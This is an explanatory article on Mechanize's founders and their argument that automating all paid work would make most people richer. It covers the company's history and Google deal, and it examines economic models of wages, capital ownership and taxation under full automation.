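# Why Mechanize's founders say automating all work would benefit humanity

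## Mechanize, its founders and their claim

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the San Francisco software company Mechanize in 2025, believe that most people would become much better off if machines took over all the work people now do for pay. They also want this automation to happen as soon as possible.

Both claims are meant to hold even if people lose their jobs. The founders accept that wages may collapse, but they expect people to live on other kinds of income. They also expect total income to grow so much that most people would still be much better off.

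The founders envision full automation, meaning that machines can do every task people now do for pay, including physical work. This goes far beyond software that writes other software, since it covers roofing, nursing, childcare and the repair of the machines themselves. Many writers define a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by comparison with the human mind. Barnett defines it by the labor market, as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labor tasks. His definition doesn't depend on whether the machine understands anything or has experiences.

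The other terms concern where people's money comes from. Capital income is what people get from owning things, such as dividends on shares, interest on savings and rent on property. Transfers are payments from the government to people, such as pensions and welfare benefits. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. Suppose an economy has a yearly income of $100 and workers get $60, a labor share of 60 percent. If full automation raised the total tenfold to $1,000 and cut the labor share to 2 percent, workers would earn $20, a third of what they had before, and the owners of capital would get $980. Whether most people were better off would depend on how many owned capital and how much of the $980 the government taxed and passed on.

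### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Before Mechanize, all three founders worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. Epoch studies what drives progress in AI and tries to forecast its effects on the economy and society. Erdil was a researcher there, and Barnett was a staff researcher. According to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, Barnett had also been a data scientist at the forecasting platform Metaculus and a scriptwriter for Rational Animations, which makes animated explainer videos.

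Epoch published some of the work in which the founders developed their views, including a long podcast in which Barnett and Erdil debated how soon AGI would arrive. But Epoch is a separate organization, and the essays on Mechanize's website were not written on Epoch's behalf.

Mechanize's product is narrower than its ambition to automate all work. According to its website, the company builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and an RL environment is a simulated workplace for an AI model. The lab gives the model an objective in the environment, such as adding a feature to a program or finding the fault in one, and the environment grades the result. The lab's training software uses the grade as a reward signal, adjusting the model so that the behavior behind high grades becomes more likely.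 Mechanize trains no models itself and has no plans for a consumer product.

GBA Eval, a test Mechanize released in May 2026, gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. Such an emulator lets an ordinary computer run games made for Nintendo's old handheld console. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), contrasted the test with older ones that check only whether a piece of code runs. Mechanize wants to know whether a model can work on a large project for a long time without help.

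Emulators suit this purpose because anyone can tell whether the games run. Much paid work offers no such check. A manager who handles a dispute between two colleagues, or an architect who talks a client out of an idea, may not learn for years whether they were right. The founders knew this from the start, and their launch announcement promised environments for that sort of work.

### The announcement of April 2025

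Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company on April 17, 2025. They wrote that its environments and tests would "enable the full automation of the economy." These would cover everything people do in their jobs: using a computer, finishing long tasks with no clear criterion of success, coordinating with others, and changing priorities when interrupted. All of these are office work. Roofing and nursing would also need robots, which Mechanize does not make, so even if its product succeeded completely, a good part of full automation would be left to others.

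In the announcement, the founders bet that the "lion's share" of AI's value would come from automating ordinary labor. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had popularized a different image, a data center full of geniuses who would compress decades of science into a few years. The founders thought the models of the day were held back because they were unreliable, lost track of long contexts, and could not carry out a long plan "without going off the rails." They expected training in realistic workplaces to fix these defects. Thirteen months after the announcement, the company thought coding agents were good enough to be worth testing on a day-long project.

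To show how large the market for automated labor could be, the founders cited what employers now pay for labor, around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. These figures show how much of the economy depends on human work, but as a revenue forecast they would be far too high. They are based on today's wages, and if machines could do all the work cheaply, competition among the machines' owners would drive the price down. The founders' own expectation about wages implies the same. When they describe the benefits for everyone else, they rely on growth, promising "vast abundance" and goods that nobody can yet imagine.

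The founders listed six backers: Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; and Marcus Abramovitch. Tech Newsday also named Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, in *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, but he was not on the company's list.

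### The backlash

Some of the anger at the launch came from people who had thought of the founders as allies. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Fortune reported that Elmore replied to Besiroglu's post on X, "This is the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI!" and then called Besiroglu a traitor.

The word makes sense only in the context of Epoch. Fortune described the group as an industry watchdog and the founders' move as a dramatic shift away from it. Outsiders had relied on Epoch's researchers for a neutral estimate of how fast the labs were advancing, and three of those researchers were now starting a business with the labs as customers. Barnett had already left Epoch when they announced the company, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

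That overlap is a real but brief conflict of interest. It is weaker evidence that the founders had slanted their earlier research, because someone who hopes to sell automation has a motive to say it is close, and Erdil had spent years at Epoch arguing that it was far off. A critic could still complain that the founders had learned what the labs would pay for while working under a watchdog's name, and forecasts of slow progress are no defense against that complaint.

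Barnett told an interviewer that automating everyone's job would be ethical if society as a whole became much wealthier: "I think that just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs." But society's total wealth can rise while many people end up worse off, so this defense works only if the new wealth reaches the people who lost their wages. According to Tech Newsday, Mechanize spoke of "radical abundance" and a possible universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but had no worked-out plan for how society should deal with the lost jobs.

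### Google hires the team

On April 24, 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million from Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. The deal valued the company at $500 million, including the new money, so the three investors got a little under 2 percent of it.

On August 5, Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four people who knew of the talks. The Next Web relayed the story in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* and attributed the price to Google's wish to catch up in AI coding. Under the terms discussed at the time, Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive license to the technology. Mechanize would continue to exist and keep ownership of what it had built. Both companies declined to comment.

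Google had completed the hiring by September 12, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays another Business Insider report in Chinese. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed a job at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers had also moved there. The article gave no final price. It said such deals, known in the industry as acqui-hires, appeal to large companies because they get the people and the technology without the antitrust review that a formal takeover would bring. Google had made a similar deal with the coding startup Windsurf.

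Erdil is now a researcher at Google DeepMind as well. 新浪网 wrote that Mechanize had lost its founding team, but Besiroglu was the only one of the three founders it named as having joined Google, and it did not say that Barnett had. Mechanize is still operating, with Guive Assadi as chief executive.

### When they expect it

The founders want full automation as soon as possible, but in 2025 Barnett expected it to take ten to twenty years, and Besiroglu and Erdil twenty to thirty. The opening segment of Patel's interview with Besiroglu and Erdil that April was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades."

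Barnett and Erdil had long disagreed about timelines. On the Epoch AI podcast, they agreed that Erdil's were about three times as long as Barnett's. Barnett guessed that a similar gap separated Barnett's timelines from Amodei's, which would make Erdil's about nine times as long as Amodei's. Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion with two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, that had produced almost the same spread, with Cotra in Barnett's position and Kokotajlo in Amodei's. The differences remained even though they had all looked at much the same evidence for years.

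Erdil has since moved a long way. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on November 27, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which means that Erdil thinks it about as likely to come before that year as after it. The early end of the 2025 range was 2045. In nineteen months, then, the forecast has come forward by at least five years, and by about fifteen if one takes the "3 decades" literally. (Patel, the host, is also one of Mechanize's investors.)

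Erdil still disagrees with Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, about how likely a software-only singularity is. In such a singularity, the stock of computer chips stays fixed and the stock of real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AIs find ways to get more research out of the same chips. That research produces still better AIs, and the loop continues until a decade of progress takes about six months. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that this will produce extreme superintelligence within a few years. Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence for such a long-running loop is too thin.

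The founders' argument about income fits much better with Erdil's slower picture. People need years to build up savings, and legislatures need years to design and pass new transfers. Under Kokotajlo's timetable, wages could disappear before either happened. Erdil does not dismiss the faster outcome. By Patel's account, the two men agreed that even a 20 percent chance requires a serious plan, and that it is a mistake to antagonize China if a global treaty may one day be necessary. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

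Erdil predicts that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those abilities are far short of being able to do every job. But 2040 is within most people's working lives. Someone who is thirty today would be forty-four, about two decades from drawing a pension.

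## Why wages could collapse while output soars

Less than three months before Mechanize launched, Barnett (2025) explained in Epoch's newsletter why full automation might make wages collapse. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* begins with the record that reassures most economists. Over two centuries of automation, wages rose and mass unemployment never became permanent. Machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AGI, as Barnett defines it, could do those other tasks too.

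### The model

Barnett uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how an economy's output depends on its inputs:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Y is total output, L is labor, and K is physical capital such as factories, roads and tools. A is productivity, which rises as technology improves. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, they equal the shares of income that go to labor and capital.

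The wage in such a market equals the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more unit of labor. No employer will pay more than a worker adds, and if the pay is lower, rival employers will bid it up. Differentiating Y with respect to L gives the formula:

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labor lowers the wage if nothing else changes. A second driver, for example, adds little to a firm with one truck. More capital or better technology raises the wage.

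If an AGI can do whatever a worker can, then a firm that runs a million AGIs has added a million workers, and L, the labor input, must include them. Their number could grow as fast as factories can make the hardware. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job. Labor could therefore grow faster than the capital it works with, and wages would crash.

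Barnett calls this version "imprecise and potentially misleading," because AGIs would also build factories and do research, which raises K and A. So suppose that labor and capital grow together. If a and b add up to exactly 1, doubling both doubles output and leaves the wage where it was. The usual argument for this assumption is to imagine a second Earth, identical to ours, which would obviously produce as much again. But the second Earth would have its own land, and real investment can't create another planet's worth. Barnett therefore adds land, W, with its own exponent:

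Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where a + b + c = 1

With land (W) fixed, doubling labor and capital less than doubles output, which economists call decreasing returns to scale. Every worker, human or machine, has less land to work with, so the wage falls even though capital has grown as fast as labor. Land here stands for any essential input that investment cannot increase.

### A worked example

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, but 0.6 is close to the American labor share, which fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official data in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Output starts at 100, of which 60 goes to workers, 30 to owners of capital and 10 to landowners. Then AGIs increase the labor supply 100-fold.

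| | Before | Labor ×100 | Labor and capital ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,585 | 6,310 |
| Wage per worker (before = 100) | 100 | 16 | 63 |
| All human wages | 60 | 9.5 | 38 |
| Human labor share | 60% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| All land rent | 10 | 158 | 631 |

If labor alone grows 100-fold, output rises about 16-fold (100^0.6) and the wage falls to about 16 percent of its old level (100^−0.4). If capital grows as well, output rises about 63-fold and the wage falls to about 63 percent of its old level. In that case, a productivity gain of about 58 percent would restore the old wage. Labor as a whole still receives 60 percent of income, but people supply only a hundredth of the labor, so they receive 0.6 percent of income.

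Growth in labor alone, or in both labor and capital, would have to be enormous to push wages down to subsistence. Suppose a worker starts out earning twenty times the cost of bare survival. If the stock of capital stayed fixed, labor would have to grow about 1,800-fold to bring the wage down to that level. If capital grew as fast as labor, both would have to grow about ten-trillion-fold.

That last figure is too optimistic because it assumes the cost of survival stays fixed. In the example, rent rises 63-fold while the wage falls, so an hour's pay rents only a hundredth as much land as before. If land rent were the only cost of survival, a twentyfold expansion of labor and capital would be enough to push the wage down to subsistence. The actual cost of food lies between these extremes, since producing it takes land but also machinery, fertilizer and transport. Barnett imagines so many AGIs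 that computer hardware competes with farms for land throughout the solar system, and a person's work no longer pays for their own food.

### How long technology can hold wages up

Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth repeatedly pushed wages back to subsistence, because more people had to live off the same land and technology improved too slowly to compensate. Afterward, innovation outpaced population growth. Barnett thinks AGI could speed up innovation enough to keep wages stable or rising for many years, even after firms have deployed it widely.

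In the worked example, the wage holds steady if productivity grows about a tenth as fast as labor and capital. If labor and capital each grew by 30 percent a year, productivity would have to grow by about 2.7 percent a year.

Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because productivity cannot grow forever. Even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs into physical limits, adding more AGIs lowers wages with nothing to offset the decline.

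This shows that productivity growth must end within the next 30,000 years, which is very little evidence about the next hundred. Barnett agrees that technology is still far from its limits. The case for a collapse within a century must depend on AGIs multiplying so fast that productivity can't keep up, which could happen long before innovation stops.

In an economy of humans, subsistence limits how far wages can fall. When wages drop below it, workers die, labor becomes scarcer and wages recover. AGIs remove that limit because they go on working as long as their output covers the cost of running them, which is mostly energy. Wages can therefore fall to that cost, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of keeping a human alive. Even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, an AGI that never tired or lost concentration would get more done with the same energy.

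In January 2025 Barnett put the chance that human wages would crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He guessed these probabilities rather than calculating them from the model. He considered the first somewhat low, partly for reasons other than technology: laws might protect human workers, customers might prefer them, and people might be slow to trust AGIs with management and government. He also stressed that the forecast was about wages, not welfare.

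### Why comparative advantage offers no rescue

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose that in an hour an AGI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AGI gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one, so the person should cook and will always be able to find work cooking. But an hour of the person's cooking saves only six minutes of the AGI's time, so nobody will pay more for it than six minutes of an AGI costs. If AGIs rent for 50 cents an hour, the person earns at most 5 cents an hour.

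Barnett objects that the principle of comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but not the size of that gain. The LessWrong post *on comparative advantage and agi* illustrates this with horses. People still keep some for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone or pay above any given level. The historical record favors the optimists. According to Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite half a century of automation. But machines could not do everything in those years, so the figure is weak evidence about a world in which they can.

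The 50 cents is an assumption too, and the economist Philip Trammell explains, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, why it could be wrong. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity could power a robot through a day's work, buyers would bid up the price of electricity, so an AGI might use little energy and still be expensive to rent. Wages would fall across the whole economy only if each additional AGI made the others less productive, for instance by crowding them onto the same land.

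### Restrepo's model, in which wages hold up

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a much better result for wages from a similar starting point. Restrepo assumes that computing power, or compute, can eventually do every kind of work and that its supply grows without limit. Some work, probably including energy production, is a bottleneck, so the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price explodes. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, and growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them.

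If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run becomes

Y = A·(Q + H)

Here Q is all the compute in the economy, H is all human work measured by the compute it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, people and machines multiplied each other's output, so better machines raised pay. After AGI, their contributions only add together. Workers earn the value of the compute they save, and that amount stays fixed while Q grows, so the labor share, H/(Q + H), approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and as many as 10^54 for all future computers, so a few billion brains would add almost nothing to the total.

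Yet total wages in this model never fall below their pre-AGI level. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, they would produce what they used to earn. A competitive economy already uses its resources to get the most output, so this move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore have been adding at least as much in the AGI economy, and their wages there are at least as high as the old ones.

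The proof depends on the assumption that labor and compute are the only scarce inputs, and that doubling both doubles output. In the worked example, this is like setting land's exponent to zero and raising capital's to 0.4. If labor and capital then grow 100-fold, the wage stays at 100 instead of falling to 63. Restrepo's assumption also rules out Barnett's short-run problem, in which AGIs multiply faster than the factories and roads they need.

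If the model includes land again, the people in the zone need fields and must outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the logic "breaks down" if other finite resources matter, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and land income together would still rise. In the worked example, they rise from 70 to 669, but nearly all of the 669 is rent, so a worker who owns no land is poorer than before.

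The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question the same assumption in *Discussion*, their response to the chapter. They note that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor for the result to hold, and they consider the gains to workers "much less assured." They also question Restrepo's comparison, because his pre-AGI economy has no compute, while today's economy is already partly automated. Wages could therefore fall from their present level without contradicting the proof.

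Tools pose a similar problem. The blog post *wages under superintelligence* describes an AI that uses every machine more productively than a person can. The AI can outbid people to rent the machines, so people end up with only what they can make with their bare hands, however fast the stock of machines grows. A commenter objected that the Amish and the Mennonites do much better than that, and that others could also withdraw into communities without AI. That seems right for people who own their farms and tools, but anyone who had to rent them would have to bid against the AI.

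### When wages rise and when they fall

Trammell, whom Patel introduced in a 2026 interview as Epoch's head of economics, sorts the possibilities by whether the economy as a whole has decreasing, constant or increasing returns to scale, and by whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or people still make the machines a little more productive. The table shows what happens to wages in each case when machines become abundant and technology does nothing further to make human labor more productive.

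| | Perfect substitutes | People still add something |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Wages fall | Unclear |
| Constant returns | Unclear | Wages rise |
| Increasing returns | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Only one of the six combinations of conditions reliably lowers wages. Barnett commented that its conditions were almost exactly his own and that he and Trammell seemed to agree. A reader asked how they could agree when Barnett thought wages were fairly likely to fall below subsistence and Trammell made any fall in wages look like a special case. Barnett replied that he found the conditions plausible, and Trammell replied that he was taking no position on them.

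Trammell gives a reason to doubt that land matters much yet. Natural resources receive a small share of income today, so constant returns are a reasonable approximation for economies not too different from ours. An economy with 100 times as much labor might be too different, but Trammell's point still makes it less likely that land will cause wages to collapse by 2045. Barnett's 1 in 3 estimate makes more sense as a bet that the number of AGIs will grow faster than physical capital.

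In the same exchange, however, Trammell said he might be more pessimistic than Barnett on balance. The table treats all capital alike, but investors can put money into robots that work alone or into tools that help people work. If the robots improve much faster, investors move money out of the tools, and wages can fall toward zero even with constant returns. If both kinds of capital improve at the same rate, wages rise.

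Newer models show a similar split. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labor but rise if the two are complements, though labor's share of income still shrinks in that second case. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) includes a case in which labor income survives near full automation if capital grows fast enough or technology makes the remaining human work productive enough.

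In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds directly to Barnett, arguing that machines are unlikely to be perfect substitutes for human workers. To be a perfect substitute, an AI would have to replace the same number of workers in every job. If an AI is worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can specialize in economics and produce more by trading with it. Even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. Horses were in a different position, because engines outperformed them by a similar margin at everything and horses couldn't learn new work such as driving a tractor.

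Tabarrok is right about the definition, but imperfect substitution is a weak defense. The AGI in the cooking example was 100 times as good as a person at one job and ten times as good at the other, and the person still earned 5 cents. As long as AGIs can do every job, their price caps human wages. Tabarrok's better argument is that capital and technology will grow along with AI, as they did when the human workforce multiplied and wages rose anyway. He also says that fairly expensive robots with humanlike intelligence would undermine his case if they replaced many workers but added little to growth.

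Jason Crawford, replying to Barnett in the newsletter Roots of Progress, asked why AI should count as labor. Power looms and trains replaced workers too, yet economists treat them as capital, and capital raises wages. Crawford expects people to move up into management, each directing a staff of AIs, and later to act as something like a board of directors for the whole economy. But looms and trains raised wages because they needed people to run them, and relabeling a machine that needs nobody doesn't change its effect on pay. Managing AIs would pay well only until AIs became better managers than people. Members of Crawford's board would live on what they own, which is roughly Barnett's conclusion too.

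### Goods that people want humans to make

Machines can't take over work just by getting better at it if people want a human to do it. People go to a concert partly to see a human perform, and a perfect robot pianist would be a different product. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell examines how far this preference could support workers, though the essay is about labor's share of income rather than the level of wages.

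Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones, and let a consumer's satisfaction be

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Human-made goods can add at most 1 to this consumer's satisfaction, while machine-made goods can add up to 10. But the consumer gradually gets enough of the machine-made goods, and their price falls faster than their quantity grows. With L fixed at 1, human-made goods take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Even a mild taste for human work could, in principle, push the labor share toward 100 percent.

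Trammell doubts that it will. Beaches and historical artifacts will stay scarce too, and will compete for the same money. Human-made goods also take time to consume, so someone who prefers a robotaxi won't take a ride with a human driver even for free, and the same may become true of human entertainment. Above all, the formula holds the list of machine-made goods fixed, while real companies keep inventing new ones. Original Coca-Cola has a loyal following and its own recipe, yet its share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because rivals kept bringing out other drinks.

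These are good reasons to expect a tiny labor share, but a tiny share may be enough to keep wages up. In the worked example, output rises 63-fold, so the old wage bill of 60 would be less than 1 percent of the new total. Americans now spend 1.1 percent of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation, and wages in that sector are just under 0.6 percent of GDP. If people in the richer economy spent 1 percent of their income on human work, total wages would be slightly higher than before AGI, although those wages would buy far less land.

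In the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, however, Restrepo argues that even an art form that everyone considered infinitely valuable would provide growing wages only for a select few. Famous musicians and athletes could earn enough to keep the average wage steady, while a roofer, whose customers don't care who fixes the roof, earned no more than it costs to run a robot.

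## Whether ordinary people would share the wealth

If a roofer can earn no more than it costs to run a robot, the roofer needs another income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, explain where they expect it to come from. Their argument that most people would end up richer has six premises:

1. Wages are only one source of income, alongside capital income and transfers.
2. Full automation would raise output at least tenfold.
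3. Most families own some assets, and in so rich an economy even a small holding would support a comfortable retirement.
4. Countries spend a larger share of their income on welfare as they get richer, so governments would support people who own nothing.
5. The rich lack the political power to stop this.
6. New goods and medical advances would improve people's lives far beyond having more of today's goods.

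The premise that people have income other than wages is uncontroversial. Tenfold growth is also a modest assumption if machines can do everything, since in the worked example above, a hundredfold increase in labor raised output 16-fold even with no new capital. The other premises are harder to defend because most of them concern who gets the money.

### Who owns the capital

Workers' share of American income is already falling. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Another official measure of workers' share stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early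 this century, then fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. AI probably explains little of this. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

Money that no longer goes to workers goes mostly to owners, and the poorer half of American households own very little. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that they held 1.1 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds in early 2026. Their total financial assets were $3.4 trillion, or about $50,000 per household before debts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). CBS News reported that the richest 1 percent owned 31.7 percent of all wealth in late 2025, the highest share since the Federal Reserve began tracking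 it in 1989.

A household with $50,000 invested at a 5 percent return receives $2,500 a year. Suppose full automation made the economy ten times larger and also gave owners the half of income that now goes to workers. Capital income would then rise twentyfold, and the household would receive $50,000 a year, which is enough to live on. The founders' claim about small holdings is therefore more plausible than it sounds, at least on average.

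But many households are far below that average. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). Many others own assets that would probably gain little from automation. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help produce robots, computers or energy. The land under it is also unlikely to make the owner rich, because land elsewhere is cheap. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The big gains would go to companies, and as of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Private companies, which most small investors cannot buy into, now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

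Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after full automation. In the past, when the rich accumulated capital, they also raised wages, because a worker with more tools produces more. This limited how far owners of capital could pull ahead of workers. Once machines need no workers, nothing limits the gap, and those who save most and earn the highest returns keep moving further ahead. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is now 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest figure on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think 0.95 is possible if there is no new redistribution.

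This doesn't refute the founders, who never promised equality. A person's share of the economy can shrink while their income grows. But people with a tiny share would lose out when bidding against the rich for things in fixed supply, such as land.

Ordinary people would do better with goods that are cheap to make. Barr described one future in which competition among AI companies makes the technology "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity," like the internet, and another in which a handful of companies keep the gains. In the first, even people without shares benefit as customers. The founders also imagine abundant fusion power, treatments that reverse aging, and mind uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer. They offer no evidence that any of these is close, but technology can make things affordable that no one could buy before. An antibiotic that the richest person in 1900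 could not have bought at any price now costs a few dollars, though a person with no income still couldn't afford it.

### Whether governments would provide

The founders expect governments to support those who own too little, and their main evidence is the history of child labor. In farming societies, children often began helping at age five because their families were too poor to let them play. Reapers, combine harvesters and power looms then allowed adults to produce much more, and parents who no longer needed their children's wages stopped sending them to work. Mass schooling followed, along with laws against child labor. The founders think future laws may treat adult labor the same way, as unnecessary or even inhumane.

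The comparison shows that a large group of people can stop working and live better for it. But the children had parents whose wages supported them. When all adults lose their wages at once, only the owners of capital can support them, and those owners don't have a parent's attachment to them. Governments also had an economic reason to pay for schools, since educated children became more productive workers.

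The growth of the welfare state is better evidence, because welfare spending consists largely of payments between strangers. In developed countries, public spending on pensions, healthcare, disability, families, housing and unemployment rose from less than a tenth of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 percent in the 21st. The founders write that nearly every country followed this pattern as it grew richer. But most adults worked throughout that period and their taxes paid for much of the spending, so the trend cannot show what governments would do if most adults had no wages to tax.

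The founders cite Qatar as a country that already lives on other people's labor. Migrants make up about 94 percent of its workforce, and only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits. Citizens get a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire as early as 50. In the founders' comparison, humanity as a whole would be in the citizens' position, with trillions of AIs and robots working in place of the migrants.

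Qatar's wealth comes mainly from natural gas, so the country is weaker evidence than it seems that people can live on the labor of others. The comparison also leaves out what would happen to the migrant workers. If Qatar replaced them with robots, its citizens could keep their pensions, but the migrants would go home with no wages or claim on the Qatari state. Many of the world's workers could end up in the same position.

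### The promise of $150,000 a year

The founders write that if US tax revenue rose tenfold along with GDP, the government could fix the funding gap in Social Security (the public pension system), lower the retirement age to 18, and pay an average of more than $150,000 per adult per year.

With about 267 million adults, that would cost $40 trillion. Federal revenue was $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, which ended three weeks before the essay appeared, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). In fiscal 2026, revenue was $5.4 trillion and total spending was $7.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Ten times the 2026 revenue is $54 trillion, which would leave $14 trillion after the pensions. The government now spends about $5.7 trillion on everything except Social Security, so that spending could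 more than double.

The difficulty lies in the assumption that revenue would keep pace with GDP, because the present system depends on wages. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for July shows where federal revenue came from in the first ten months of the fiscal year:

| Source | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,369 | 53% |
| Social insurance taxes, mostly on pay | 1,523 | 34% |
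| Corporate income taxes | 293 | 7% |
| Everything else | 300 | 7% |

Some of the individual income tax falls on dividends and other capital income, so taxes withheld at the source, mainly from paychecks, are a better guide to how much government revenue depends on wages. They made up $2,228 billion of the $3,320 billion the government collected in the first seven months of the fiscal year, or 67 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

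If wages collapsed, most of that two-thirds would disappear. If the remaining third grew tenfold, it would bring in about $18 trillion, less than half the pensions' $40 trillion cost. But capital income would grow faster than the economy. If all of that third came from capital and grew twentyfold, it would raise about $36 trillion, which still wouldn't cover the pensions and would leave nothing for defense, healthcare or interest on the debt.

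The government would therefore have to tax capital more heavily, although total taxes need not rise as a share of GDP. Higher profits alone don't guarantee more tax revenue. Corporate profits reached a record share of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). But The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reported that corporate tax receipts had fallen by 24 percent over the first nine months of the fiscal year.

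Trammell and Patel think a steep, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality, and that it would be hard to collect. People are reluctant to emigrate to avoid a tax, but investors can put their next factory in another country. Today that factory needs skilled workers nearby, but a fully automated one could go almost anywhere. Fast growth would make the problem worse, because most of the capital would be new. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all later returns are invested in the other. With a 5 percent return, it takes nearly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other, but with a 100 percent return, it takes less than a year. Governments could agree on a common tax, but a country that stayed out might attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest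 and no longer had to fear their sanctions.

Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources, which cannot move abroad, receive about 5 percent of the world's income. Taxing that income would raise too little to hold down inequality, but it could pay for a basic income. If the American share were also 5 percent and the economy were ten times as large, taxing all of it would raise half of today's GDP, or nearly $60,000 per adult. A rich country could therefore probably keep its people out of poverty under full automation, even if much of its capital moved abroad. Legislators would have to pass the new taxes before the old ones stopped raising enough revenue.

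### People outside the rich democracies

The founders acknowledge that people with nothing but their wages "may live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve," but they call this risk "quite small," at least for citizens of high-income democracies. Most of humanity lives elsewhere, and the founders offer these people little beyond a general expectation that welfare programs will grow as the world gets richer.

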